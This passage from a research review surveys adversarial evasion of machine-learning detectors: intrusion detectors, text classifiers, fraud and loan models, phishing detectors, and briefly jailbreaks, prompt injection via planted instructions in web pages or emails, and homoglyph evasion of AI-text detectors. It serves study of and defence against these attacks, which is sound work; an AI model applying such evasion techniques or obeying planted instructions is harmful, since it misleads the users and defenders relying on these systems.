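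Raj, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, defend testing with normalised features. They argue that this measures the model's own robustness, separately from what an attacker can do to packets, and that changes of up to 0.1 on the normalised scale are modest enough for an attacker to plausibly make. The first argument is reasonable if nobody reads the result as a forecast of real attacks. The second is weaker, because small changes to individual features can still violate the formulas that connect them. Their 30 features also include the flow's identifier, port numbers and timestamp, and no adjustment of packet sizes or timing would produce a slightly different identifier.

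Two studies restrict the attack and repair the record afterwards. Atif and Ali (2026), in *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML*, move each malicious flow part of the way towards the average benign flow. If x is the malicious record and μ is the benign average, the changed record is

x′ = (1 − ε)x + εμ,

so ε = 0.2 moves every changeable feature a fifth of the way. A projection then removes negative values, rounds packet and byte counts, prevents retransmitted bytes from exceeding total bytes, and restores categories such as the protocol. This leaves 23 of 29 features changeable. The rule separates numbers from categories, not the attacker's traffic from the server's, so the attack can also change numbers that describe the replies.

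Zaro's restriction is closer to what a real attacker can control. The attack can change 42 of the 82 features, all of which describe either the packets the attacker sends or the flow as a whole. It does not change features of the server's replies. After each change, the program keeps values within the range of the training data, rounds features that must be whole numbers, and restores the order of each minimum, mean and maximum.

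All five studies attacked models built from decision trees. The table gives one result from each. F1 is a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of attacks detected with the share of alerts that are correct.

| Study | Changeable features | Model and budget | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raj and colleagues | All 30 | Random forest, 0.01 | Accuracy fell from 99.98% to about 27% |
| Rajhans and Khawarev | All 43 | XGBoost, average from 0 to 0.3 | 97.4% accuracy before the attack, 29.9% on average under it |
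| Nassiri and colleagues | All 114 | XGBoost, 0.5 | 64.7% of correct labels changed, against 26.1% for random noise |
| Atif and Ali | 23 of 29 | XGBoost, a fifth of the way to the benign average | F1 fell from 0.997 to 0.619 |
| Zaro | 42 of 82, none from replies | Random forest and XGBoost, up to 0.2 | Both still detected about 99.7% of attacks |

The tree models did badly in the four studies where the attack could change features of the server's replies, and almost perfectly in the one where it couldn't. The studies used different data, budgets and measures, so the table doesn't prove that the restriction caused the difference. But Zaro suggests, without checking, that the trees may rely on replies and flags, which the attack couldn't change.

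The way Nassiri and colleagues prepared CIC-IDS2017 offers some support for this explanation. They removed seven features because each alone separated attacks from benign traffic with more than 97% accuracy. Four of the seven describe the size of packets from the server. If replies identify attacks that well, a detector is likely to rely on them, and an attack that can change them will look much stronger than a real one. A direct test would be to attack the same model twice, once with the reply features free to change and once with them fixed.

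Neural networks withstood attacks better than tree models in two studies but worse in a third, so the results would lead a developer to opposite choices. In Raj and colleagues' tests, a network kept 95.5% accuracy at the budget where the random forest collapsed, though the comparison is slightly uneven because they designed the attacks on the network and then reused them on the forest. In Atif and Ali's tests, the language model RoBERTa, which receives each flow as text, still had an F1 of 0.968 when XGBoost had fallen to 0.619. But in Zaro's tests the networks were the weaker models, with detection as low as 90.9% at budgets up to 0.2.

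Zaro also found that, even after projection, 74% to 93% of the changed flows broke at least one of eight formulas that held for every original test flow, such as bytes per second being total bytes divided by duration. Zaro then repeated most of the attacks, recomputing the dependent features after every step. The worst detection rate for one neural network rose from 90.9% to 94.3%, the other's fell from 94.6% to 93.2%, and the tree models' rates hardly changed. Ignoring the formulas had therefore made little difference to the conclusions here. However, the repaired records are still not guaranteed to match any possible sequence of packets.

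A detector that withstands small changes to an attack may still miss a kind of attack it wasn't trained on. Zaro removed one family of attacks at a time from the training data, such as port scans or password guessing, and tested the detectors on the omitted family. The average detection rate was 76.2% for the random forest, 40.2% for XGBoost and under 26% for both neural networks. An attacker with several methods might do better to switch methods than to disguise one the detector was trained on.

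### Certificates limited to controllable features

A certificate is stronger evidence of robustness than a failed attack, because it proves that no change within a stated set would alter the detector's label. If the set includes only changes to features that an attacker controls, the detector can rely on the other features, and the proof may be easier to obtain.

For the tree models, Zaro expressed the search for an evasion as a mathematical program that a solver can settle exactly. With a budget of 0.2, which lets an attacker roughly double a typical feature, the solver proved for at least 99.8% of the tested attack flows that no permitted change would hide the flow from the random forest. For XGBoost the figure was 100.0%. The permitted changes include changes to duration, mean gaps and rates, so they cover the side effects of many delays and padded packets, as long as each feature stays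 within the budget and the replies and flags stay the same.

Li's certificate uses randomised smoothing, which works for models too large for an exact search. The system adds random noise to a record many times, classifies every noisy copy and outputs the most common label. If σ is the size of the noise and p is the probability of the most common label, the label can't change for any perturbation with an L2 norm of at most

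R = σ Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, for instance, R = 0.25 × 1.28 = 0.32. In practice the system estimates p from 200 copies and uses a cautious lower bound, so each certificate holds with 99.9% confidence.

Li adds noise only to the directly controllable features, of which CIC-IDS-2018 has 14. An attacker who can move each by at most 0.05 on the normalised scale can change a record by an L2 norm of at most 0.05 × √14 ≈ 0.187, so a record with R = 0.32 is safe from all such changes. Li tested two language models trained to classify flows. They gave the correct label with a large enough R for 69.4% and 55.0% of the test records in CIC-IDS-2018, and for 65.0% and 100% in HIKARI-2021.

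Restricting the noise didn't always help. Li compared it with adding noise to every feature during training and certification, using a smaller radius of 0.05. For one language model, restricting the noise raised the share of records that were both classified correctly and certified from 57% to 76% on CIC-IDS-2018, but lowered it from 99% to 82% on HIKARI-2021. The certificate for all features also covers more kinds of change.

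The restricted certificate has a more serious weakness, because it applies only if every other feature stays exactly the same. In the small flow above, delaying one packet doubled the mean gap between packets, a feature Li classes as indirectly controllable in CIC-IDS-2018. The delayed flow is therefore outside the certified set, however short the delay. Li notes that dependencies between features only make the certificate more cautious than necessary. This is true of dependencies within the controllable group, but not when a controllable action also changes a feature outside that group.

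Li's second paper removes these side effects from the detector's input. Its detector outputs a set of labels that should include the correct one with a chosen probability. Li first tried adjusting the system on traffic with random changes to the controllable features, but an attack that could query the detector's scores lowered the share of sets containing the correct label by up to 19 percentage points. The alternative is to discard every feature the attacker controls and every feature computed from one of those. In the small flow, only the server's 600 bytes would remain.

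The attacker is assumed to control nothing that affects the remaining features, so the guarantee is exact and needs no perturbation budget. In 180 attempts, the attack never changed the detector's input. When Li discarded only the controllable features and kept those computed from them, a gap of 0.5 to 1.0 percentage points remained. Discarding both kinds lowered accuracy on ordinary traffic by 7 to 14 points. The guarantee also depends on the server's replies staying the same, and an attacker who sends a different request may get a different reply.

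## Discrete words and preserved meaning in text

An attacker who writes a review, an email or a post chooses every character of it. The text doesn't include a server's replies, as network traffic does, and a clumsy sentence doesn't crash the way a damaged program does. But words and characters are discrete, so the attacker can only replace one with another, not shift it by a small amount. The changed text must also still convey the attacker's intended message to its readers.

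### Words as points in space

A neural network computes with numbers, so a text classifier first looks up each word's embedding, a list of numbers learned from data that represents the word. Words that occur in similar contexts tend to have similar embeddings. *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016) attacks a movie review classifier that has a dictionary of about 10,000 words and uses 128 numbers per word. A review of 71 words becomes 71 × 128 = 9,088 numbers. The attacker can't set these numbers separately, because each block of 128 has to be the embedding of some word.

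Suppose a toy spam filter uses embeddings of only two numbers, and the score of a message depends on a single word at the point (v₁, v₂):

g = v₁ + v₂ − 2.

"Free" is at (2, 1) and scores 1, so the filter labels the message spam. The score's gradient is 1 for both numbers, so the most efficient attack lowers them equally. Lowering each by 0.6 gives (1.4, 0.4), which scores −0.2. The perturbation has an L2 norm of only 0.85, but no word lies at (1.4, 0.4).

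| Point | Position | Distance from the ideal point | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal point, no word | (1.4, 0.4) | 0 | −0.2 |
| "gratis" | (1.8, 0.5) | 0.41 | 0.3 |
| "complimentary" | (1.6, 1.1) | 0.73 | 0.7 |
| "costly" | (0.6, 0.5) | 0.81 | −0.9 |

The attacker has to use a real word, and the nearest is "gratis". It scores 0.3, so the filter still classifies the message as spam. "Costly" would get past the filter, but it means the opposite of what the spammer wants to say.

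Words with opposite meanings can be close together in real embeddings too. In *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016) found that "bad" was among the ten nearest neighbours of "good" in an ordinary classifier's embeddings, because both words can describe the same nouns.

Rounding pixel values is a milder version of this problem. It changes a pixel by at most half a level out of 255, whereas the move to "gratis" is about half as long as the perturbation.

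Discreteness is less of an obstacle in longer texts, which offer many words to replace. For a chosen word, Papernot and colleagues computed the direction in which each of the 128 numbers representing it should move to change the label. They then picked the dictionary word whose difference from the original best matched those directions, and repeated this with other words until the label flipped. The attack succeeded on all 2,000 training reviews, changing an average of 9.18 words in reviews that averaged 71.06 words. But in one review it replaced "I" with "Excellent", so the review began "Excellent wouldn't rent this one". Papernot and colleagues left preserving grammar and meaning to future work.

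Embeddings that match no word can still be useful in training. Miyato and colleagues shifted the embeddings of movie reviews in the most harmful direction, within an L2 budget, and trained the classifier to withstand the shift. A version that also used unlabelled reviews cut the error rate on ordinary reviews from 7.39% to 5.91%. Miyato and colleagues did not present this as a defence, because the shifted embeddings match no word and an attacker presumably can't access the embeddings.

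*Interpretable Adversarial Perturbation in Input Embedding Space for Text* (2018) restricts shifts in a word's embedding to directions that lead towards existing words. This makes a perturbation easier for a person to interpret, but a short step from the embedding of "free" towards that of "gratis" still ends at a point between the two words.

### Replacing words and letters

Later attacks avoid in-between points by listing replacements for each word and searching for ones that change the label. TextFooler, a widely studied example, takes the 50 nearest words in an embedding space designed to place synonyms close together and opposites far apart. It rejects a replacement if automatic similarity scores fall below set limits.

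BERT-Attack instead uses the language model BERT to suggest 48 words that would fit in the same place. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust!*, point out that a word can fit the context without preserving the meaning. For example, replacing "wonderful" with "dreadful" in "The film was wonderful" produces a grammatical sentence with the opposite meaning.

Other attacks change letters. Most readers will understand "fr3e" as "free", but a classifier that looks up whole words won't find it in its dictionary. An attacker can also use look-alike letters from other alphabets. In *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026), such letters got machine-written text past a detector in 41% of cases. Converting them to ordinary Latin letters before classification cut the rate to 2%. These edits preserve the meaning, but preprocessing removes them, as it does unused permissions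 in an Android app.

Preprocessing can't easily undo word changes, but these changes may alter the text's meaning. If an attack rewrites a hostile review until it is no longer hostile, a classifier that changes its label has made no mistake. Modified malware must likewise keep working, but researchers can test this by running it in a sandbox, and no equivalent test exists for a sentence's meaning. Attack programs rely on similarity scores instead, and only people can check whether those scores are right.

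### Asking people whether the meaning survived

In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) tested whether TextFooler and an attack based on a genetic algorithm preserved the meaning of the text they changed. For each combination of attack and dataset, they took 100 successful adversarial examples. Ten crowdworkers rated each example from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree) on whether the changes preserved the original meaning. TextFooler averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack 2.70, both below the researchers' threshold of 4. In one sentence, TextFooler changed "riveting" to "baffling" and "romantic ride" to "sappy motorbike".

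Morris and colleagues then tightened TextFooler's similarity limits and added a grammar checker. The average rating rose to about 4, but the attack's success rate on five datasets fell from 85.0–95.1% to 5.3–14.8%. Removing only the stricter limit on word similarity raised it to 52.9–87.1%. Most of the attack's apparent strength therefore came from replacements that weren't close synonyms. The strict limits probably also excluded some valid attacks, since Hauser and colleagues found that people accepted some replacements with lower similarity scores.

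In a larger study, *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) showed 378 participants short positive or negative reviews, some unaltered and some changed by one of nine word-based attacks. Participants gave 28.14% of the changed reviews the opposite label from the original. But they also mislabelled 11.22% of the unaltered reviews, so the attacks account for only about 17 percentage points.

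Participants' accuracy varied widely across the nine attacks. They chose the original label only 55.4% of the time for BAE and CLARE, little better than guessing. For four other attacks, including TextFooler, they did not do significantly worse than on unaltered reviews.

Participants judged 60.33% of the changed reviews to be computer-altered, compared with 21.43% of the originals. Changing more words made a review look more suspicious but had no measurable effect on whether participants chose the right label, so a tighter limit on the number of changed words probably would not have made more of the attacks valid.

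Hauser and colleagues applied the strictest test, which requires every replacement in a text to preserve the meaning. Crowdworkers rated single replacements on a scale from 1 to 7, and an average of 5 counted as a pass. If a replacement passes with probability q, and the replacements are independent, an attack that changes i words is valid with probability

qⁱ.

When the workers could see the surrounding text, 24% of TextFooler's replacements passed. The chance of a valid attack is then 24% with one changed word, about 6% with two and about 1% with three. Averaging over the number of words the attacks changed, Hauser and colleagues estimated that 96% to 99% of successful attacks were invalid, depending on the method.

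The three studies used different texts, but all of them tested TextFooler.

| Study | Question for the judges | Result for TextFooler |
|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Do the changes preserve the meaning? | 3.28 out of 5, with a pass mark of 4 |
| Dyrmishi and colleagues | Is this review positive or negative? | 85.9% chose the original label, against 88.8% for unaltered reviews |
| Hauser and colleagues | Does this replacement preserve the meaning? | An estimated 4% of attacks valid |

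The results differ so much mainly because the questions were different. A review can lose most of its detail and still be clearly negative. The right question depends on what the attacker wants. Someone who posts abuse needs the text to stay abusive, while someone who spreads a particular false claim needs the text to keep making that claim. Published success rates for word replacement were too high under any of these tests, but how much too high depends on the attacker's goal.

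Herel, Cisneros and Mikolov (2022), in *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks*, also estimate that up to 70% of the examples that attacks generate should be discarded because they don't preserve meaning. *Adversarial GLUE* (2021) reports a higher rejection rate, more than 85% for most attacks, but this doesn't measure only changes in meaning, since about 60% to 80% of examples were rejected because they didn't transfer well to other models.

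### Rewriting instead of replacing

Word replacement was still producing invalid texts in 2024. *Overview of the CLEF-2024 CheckThat! Lab Task 6* (Przybyła, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a competition to attack misinformation classifiers. One entry, BeamAttack, did well on automatic scores. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) reports that human judges found the meaning preserved in only 7% of BeamAttack's texts and changed in 63%, and found the other 30% nonsensical. Nearly all the texts they judged came from attacks on a hardened classifier, which may have required more drastic changes.

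Language models can now rephrase whole passages, which has made valid attacks much easier to produce. In *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models*, Przybyła, McGill and Saggion (2024) used a language model to rephrase parts of a text, split the results into small changes and searched for a combination that flipped the label. They allowed 50 queries per text, in line with estimates that social media sites accept 10 to 100 posts a day from one user. Two linguists compared the results with those of word-replacement attacks. When they had a preference, they judged the rephrased version closer in meaning to the original in 64% to 75% of cases, depending on the task. This comparison shows that rephrasing preserves meaning better than word replacement, but it doesn't measure how often rephrasing preserves meaning.

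*LLM-Based Adversarial Persuasion Attacks on Fact-Checking Systems* (2026) measured that more directly. Annotators checked 690 claims that a language model had rewritten with 23 persuasion techniques. The researchers kept only the 15 techniques that preserved the claim's true or false label in more than 80% of cases. Those 15 preserved it in 90.22% of cases, a rate that partly reflects this selection.

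*Paraphrasing Adversarial Attack on LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) tested paraphrased abstracts designed to raise the scores that language models give to scientific papers. Three annotators found no significant difference in meaning between these and ordinary paraphrases.

*Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues, 2026) compared how people and a language model rewrote personal statements to change the verdict of a text-based lie detector. Both had up to ten attempts per statement, with the detector's confidence shown after each one.

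A separate group of 349 raters judged whether each version followed realistically from a three-sentence summary of the original. The language model's versions scored as well as the originals, while the human versions scored worse. The researchers removed the 70 lowest-rated versions. The summary leaves out most details, so this check could miss smaller changes in meaning.

| Task | People succeeded | Language model succeeded |
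|---|---|---|
| Make a lie look true | 52.7% | 90.6% |
| Make a true statement look like a lie | 52.2% | 4.2% |

The language model kept the meaning in both tasks but nearly always failed at the second. According to Pfründer and colleagues, it made generic changes that the detector associates with truth, regardless of which verdict it was supposed to produce. An attacker can have full control over a text and still not know which changes will help.

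Readers may not notice careful edits either, especially in long documents. In *Breaking the Reviewer* (2025), annotators tried to identify scientific papers that BERT-Attack had altered and were right 50% of the time, no better than guessing. In an earlier study by Dyrmishi and colleagues, participants suspected 63.9% of the short reviews that the same attack had changed. Those reviews had at most 50 words, so an odd word was probably easier to spot.

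A paraphrase can change almost every word and keep the meaning, while deleting "not" changes one word and reverses it. A budget on the number of changed words therefore allows some edits that defeat the attacker's purpose and forbids others that would serve it.

### When there is no original text

The attacks so far start from a text that the attacker wants to get past a classifier. A chatbot user who wants an answer that the developer has trained the model to refuse can use any wording, because there is no original message whose meaning must be preserved. A perturbation budget, which limits changes to an original, therefore doesn't apply.

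Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, explain why researchers limited how much an attacker could change an image but rarely set such limits for language models. Replacing a picture of a cat with one of a dog is not an interesting attack on an image classifier, because the correct label changes too. Researchers therefore required the new picture to stay close to the old one. But a harmful answer from a language model counts as a failure whatever the input was, so there is no reason to require the attacker's input to resemble a particular text.

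Defences are harder to compare for text than for images, where researchers could test two defences against the same set of small perturbations. Failing such a test showed that a system was insecure, although passing didn't prove it was secure. Without a limit on text inputs, two teams may test quite different attacks, and neither can search more than a tiny part of the possible texts.

Success is also harder to define, because "harmful" has no formal definition, whereas wrong labels are easy to count. Researchers often use a second language model as a judge, and Rando and colleagues note that many such setups count every answer that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, even if it is harmless. A defence that resembles the judge can score almost perfectly and still let through the harmful answers that the judge misses. Companies also update their models without announcing it, so researchers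 who repeat an experiment may be testing a different system.

Rando and colleagues also discuss the opposing view, that the field has moved from an artificial problem to the real one. Researchers could still choose a narrower problem, for example by letting the attacker add only a prefix of fixed length. Rando and colleagues favour well-defined problems of this kind for scientific work, and want papers to state whether they study a real vulnerability or a formal problem. This seems sensible, since a limit on the attacker's changes can help researchers compare methods even if no real user faces that limit.

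Some attackers control only part of a language model's input. In a prompt injection, the attacker plants instructions in material the model will process, such as a web page or an email. The attacker can write anything in the planted text but can't change the rest of the input, including the user's request, much like the append-only adversary in *JevBreak*.

### Three levels of access to a language model

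An attacker's control over the input also depends on how they access the model. Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokeniser divides it into tokens, which are words, parts of words or other short strings from a fixed list. The model then looks up an embedding for each token.

Someone who types text can choose each character independently but not each token, because the tokeniser determines how the characters are grouped. Suppose a toy tokeniser has only the tokens "a", "b" and "ab", and always takes the longest one that fits. Adding a "b" after an "a" replaces the token "a" with "ab", so no text produces the token "a" followed by the token "b". The other eight sequences of two tokens are all possible.

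An attacker who can send token sequences directly doesn't have this restriction. This requires an interface that accepts token numbers instead of text, or control of the software that runs the tokeniser. With V as the list of tokens and a sequence of length n, the attacker can reach every combination in

V × V × … × V (n times).

If each position in the sequence counts as a feature, the attacker has all three freedoms. But they still have to choose from a finite vocabulary at each position, so they can't reach the points between embeddings.

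When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy and replace the embeddings with any numbers. In the toy word space, they could enter (1.4, 0.4) directly, without finding a word there. The assumption that attackers can change features arbitrarily is then true, within the limits of memory and numerical precision. Miyato and colleagues avoid calling their training method a defence because the attacker presumably can't reach the embeddings, but an attacker running their own copy of the model can.

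| Access | What the attacker sets directly | Remaining limit on the input |
|---|---|---|
| Typing text | Each character | Only token sequences that the tokeniser produces |
| Sending token sequences | Each token | Only tokens on the list |
| Running the weights | Each number in each embedding | Memory and numerical precision |

Rando and colleagues point out that an attacker with the weights can change the inputs and also the model itself, for example by training it further. This makes the attacker strictly more powerful than one who controls only the input, so a test that allows arbitrary embeddings but keeps the weights fixed still underestimates this attacker.

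These extra powers apply only to the attacker's own copy. If a social media site filters posts with a model whose weights are public, a spammer who downloads the weights still has to send the site a post made of real words. But someone who wants information from a language model can use these powers, because they only need an answer from their own copy.

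## What changes cost and what attackers do

An attacker who can make a change may still have no reason to, because the change can cost more than a successful attack would earn. Perturbation budgets don't include money, time or the value of success.

### Why a norm is a poor price

Under a norm, changes of the same size count equally, at least between features on the same scale. Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, argue that attackers' real costs are quite different. For a dataset of about 300,000 home-loan applicants, they estimated what a dishonest applicant would have to pay to change each entry.

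| Change to the application | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| Email address, or the day or hour of applying | $0.10 each |
| Income | $1 per extra dollar |
| Phone | $10 |
| Car ownership, transferred for a short time | $100 |
| Level of education, for example with a fake diploma | $1,000 |
| Outside credit score | $10,000 per step |

Each record has yes-or-no entries for an email address, a mobile phone and a car. Changing any one of them from 0 to 1 moves the record the same distance under every norm, but the estimated cost is $0.10 for the email address, $10 for the phone and $100 for the car.

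The price can also depend on the starting value. One way to raise a credit score is piggybacking, in which someone with a good credit history shares an account for a fee. Kireev and colleagues assume that scores run from 0 to 1 and that each such deal moves the buyer's score halfway to 1. Going from a score of s to s′ then takes

n = log₂((1 − s)/(1 − s′))

deals. A rise from 0.5 to 0.75 takes one deal, and so does a rise from 0.9 to 0.95. At $10,000 a deal, the same money buys a change of 0.25 in one case and 0.05 in the other. Nobody outside the credit agencies knows their exact formulas, so this is only an illustration.

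Some changes take no effort but are useless to the attacker. A fraudster might get a $2,000 payment past a detector by lowering it to $20, but would then receive only $20. Removing the text-message permission from the toy malware had the same drawback.

### Cost, gain and utility

Dalvi and colleagues and Lowd and Meek had already put prices on changes. Kireev and colleagues return to that approach and let the value of success differ from one attack to another. If G(x′) is what the attacker gains from a successful attack with the record x′, the utility of the attack is

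u(x′) = G(x′) − Σ cᵢ(xᵢ, xᵢ′),

where cᵢ is the price of changing feature i. The attacker goes ahead only if x′ fools the classifier and u(x′) is at least τ, the smallest profit that makes the attack worth the trouble. When the changes don't affect the gain, this amounts to a separate budget of G(x) − τ for each record. With τ = 0, a fraudster would spend up to $15 to disguise a $15 payment and up to $2,000 to disguise a $2,000 one.

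Suppose a fraudster wants to get a $200 payment past a toy detector, and each attack in the table would succeed. For payment fraud, Kireev and colleagues price a different type of device at $0.10, a different email domain at $0.20 and a different type of card at $20. The detector represents each categorical feature with a 1 for the type that applies and a 0 for each of the others, so switching types changes two numbers by 1. It divides the payment amount by $1,000.

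| Attack | L2 size | Cost | Gain | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower the amount to $20 | 0.18 | $0 | $20 | $20 |
| Switch the card type | 1.41 | $20 | $200 | $180 |
| Switch the device type and email domain | 2 | $0.30 | $200 | $199.70 |

Among these three attacks, larger changes are more profitable. A test with an L2 budget of 1.5 would allow the two less profitable attacks and rule out the one a sensible fraudster would choose. On a $15 payment, switching the card would lose the fraudster $5, while switching the device and email domain would still earn $14.70.

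In the model, the attacker can query the classifier and discard failed attempts before paying for them. An attacker who can't test changes first has to multiply the gain by the chance of success, but cheap changes can still be worth trying. If that chance is 5%, the $200 payment is worth $10 on average, so switching the card loses $10 and switching the device and email domain earns $9.70.

Kireev and colleagues tested these ideas on a dataset of about 600,000 financial transactions. With a budget of $10, too little for a new card, their attack succeeded on 45.3% of correctly classified transactions, averaged across three types of model. Raising the budget to $30, which covers a new card, increased the rate only to 56.6%. Against a neural network called TabNet, the attack could disguise nearly every transaction, at an average profit of up to $125.

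These profits are probably too high because they include the whole payment as gain. The prices are rough estimates for hypothetical attackers. Kireev and colleagues also chose features that don't depend on one another, so their attacker can still change each feature independently, as in Dalvi and colleagues' model.

On the loan data, training models to resist attacks up to one fixed cost gave little protection against attackers who spend more on bigger loans, and some settings increased the attackers' profit. Training with a separate budget for each loan worked better. A version that tolerated attacker profits of up to $1 million still cut the attack's success rate by 40% without lowering accuracy. The defender has to guess the attacker's costs, but guessing too low is safe because an attacker whose costs are higher than the guess can afford fewer changes.

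A simpler defence is to ignore every feature that the attacker can change. For a detector of automated Twitter accounts, this lowered accuracy only from 77.5% to 77.3%. For payment fraud it lowered accuracy from 75.5% to 68.5%, and for loans from 68.0% to 55.6%, which is not far above guessing.

### Strategic classification

People who aren't attackers also adapt to classifiers when they benefit from doing so. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models this as a game between a Jury, which publishes a classifier, and a Contestant, who then decides whether to change their features. Acceptance is worth +1 to the Contestant and rejection −1, so changing features is worthwhile if it turns a rejection into an acceptance at a cost of up to 2.

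Suppose a lender wants to accept people whose original score is above 5. Raising the score by one point costs an applicant 1, and being accepted is worth 2. If the lender sets the threshold at 5, everyone with an original score above 3 will find it worth paying to reach it. If the lender sets it at 7, only people above 5 will. Every decision is then correct, but reliable applicants with scores between 5 and 7 have to spend money to be accepted. Hardt and colleagues' algorithm finds such a threshold from labelled examples. It tries a limited number of candidates, predicts who would pay to reach each one, and keeps the one with the fewest errors.

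The result depends on getting the costs right. In one experiment in *Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2021), a model that ignored strategic behaviour was 81% accurate before people could respond to it and about 54% accurate afterwards, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing. A model trained with the correct costs was about 80% accurate. Hardt and colleagues' algorithm also requires costs of a particular form. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that, for general costs, finding even a locally optimal classifier is computationally hard.

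Kireev and colleagues note that this literature doesn't treat the people being classified as adversaries and usually gives success the same value for everyone. Another difference is that some responses to a classifier are welcome. An applicant who pays a stranger to share a credit account is gaming the classifier, because their score rises without them becoming more likely to repay. An applicant who pays off old debts may raise their score by the same amount and also become a safer borrower, so the lender should accept them.

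A forged document and a permanent change in a person's life may produce the same feature vector, and Kireev and colleagues' price list puts both in its $1,000 group. Their definition of an attack doesn't require the true label to stay the same. This makes sense for fraud, where an attacker is a threat whenever a profitable payment gets through. For loans, it would count some people who really improved their finances as successful attackers, and a model trained to resist them would not respond to real improvements.

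### How phishers evade detectors

We can use a price list to predict what a profit-seeking attacker would do, but there is less evidence about what attackers actually do. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that attackers mostly use simple tactics. Their main evidence comes from phishing pages, which imitate well-known companies' websites to steal passwords. A security company gave the researchers records from a commercial detector that uses several image classifiers to examine how a page looks.

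In July 2022 the detector analysed hundreds of thousands of pages and gave uncertain results for 9,174 of them. Two of the researchers went through about 4,600 of these, stopping when they had found 100 possible adversarial examples. Most of the others were unlike anything in the training data, for example because a company had a new logo.

The 100 pages used tricks that need no mathematics. Twenty-five changed the style of the company's name, 23 blurred the logo, 20 used cropping and 16 left the name out. Some combined several tricks. Phishers have used some of these methods for decades to defeat software that reads text in images.

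The researchers say they can't rule out that some of the pages came from a gradient attack, because an optimised page can look like a lucky guess. In slides for a 2023 talk, Apruzzese and colleagues answer "We cannot prove it (yet)" to the question of whether real attackers compute gradients. The sample also includes only pages that left the detector uncertain, so it would miss an attacker who pushed the score far into the benign range, as Biggio and colleagues recommend.

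The study is about how attackers choose their changes, not how freely they can make them. Someone who builds a fake login page can set every pixel of the logo, and could upload an image produced by the Carlini and Wagner attack. The phishers in the study blurred a logo, though they probably had close to arbitrary control over the pixels.

A phisher who evades the detector still gains nothing if the visitor recognises the fake. Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues (2023), in *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?*, obtained hundreds of phishing pages that had got past a commercial detector and judged most of them "poorly crafted". They showed a selection to 126 people without mentioning phishing. Some well-made pages fooled most participants, including IT experts, but most participants easily recognised other pages as fake. A heavily distorted logo may therefore get a page past the detector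 but fool fewer visitors.

### Queries, time and several layers of defence

Researchers often measure the effort an attack takes by the number of queries it makes. Apruzzese and colleagues tested this measure on data from a 2021 competition. Contestants had to alter ten phishing pages to get them all past seven detectors without changing how the pages looked, and four teams succeeded.

| Place | Queries | What is known about the work |
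|---|---|---|
| 1 | 320 | Two people, finished on day 42 |
| 2 | 343 | No published method |
| 3 | 608 | One person, finished on day 12 |
| 4 | 9,982 | Probably automated, with little human effort |

The winners made the fewest queries because they used detailed knowledge of web pages and waited to see how their rivals did. They spent part of the 42 days waiting rather than working. Still, a phisher who pays for labour and can query freely might prefer the method that came fourth.

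Attackers are less likely to be able to query a large service freely. Apruzzese and colleagues describe how Facebook fights spam with four layers of defence, which check for automated activity, fake or stolen accounts, unusual behaviour and finally forbidden content. Most evasion research studies attacks on a content classifier like those in the last layer. A spammer who sends thousands of test posts may never reach that layer, because the first one blocks rapid automated queries. A blocked spammer also doesn't learn which layer was responsible, and the same post can get different responses at different times.

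### What practitioners say about access

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, asked 271 people who work with AI in industry what outsiders can do with their systems. Only 4.1% said outsiders had access to both the model and its inputs, which a white-box evasion attack requires. The figure rises to 34.6% for evasion attacks that don't require access to the model. Almost half (48.1%) said outsiders couldn't query the model.

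Limits on queries tended to be either strict or absent. Attackers could make fewer than 100 queries in about 15.5% of cases, and unlimited queries in about the same share. Of 11 black-box attacks that Grosse and colleagues took from an earlier review, eight needed between 100 and 1,000 queries. Only 4.8% of practitioners reported a limit in that range, but these attacks would also work for another 24.1% whose limit was higher or absent.

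Grosse and colleagues put the survey's margin of error at around 6%. The sample leans towards Europe, and a quarter of participants skipped at least one of the main questions about access. The answers cover only the routes that practitioners know about, so real exposure may be greater. Grosse and colleagues asked whether outsiders can submit inputs, not which features outsiders can change, so the 34.6% is not an estimate of how often attackers can change features arbitrarily. For example, a bank that accepts online applications gives outsiders access to its model's inputs, but an applicant can't set the interest rate.

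Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed the 88 papers on attacks and defences for machine learning that appeared at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. The experiments used images in 63% of the papers and concerned malware, phishing or network intrusion in only 5%. A fifth of the papers tested a real system. According to the slides, only three gave a cost in dollars, and none of those costs included people's time. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020), a broader review, describes ten common pitfalls in security research, including unsuitable threat models, and finds that they can lead researchers to overestimate how well their systems perform.

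### What incident records contain

Few public records describe evasion attacks of the kind that researchers study. In August 2022, Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of more than 1,600 reports of AI failures. A search for "evasion" returned two results, and a search for "adversarial machine learning" returned six.

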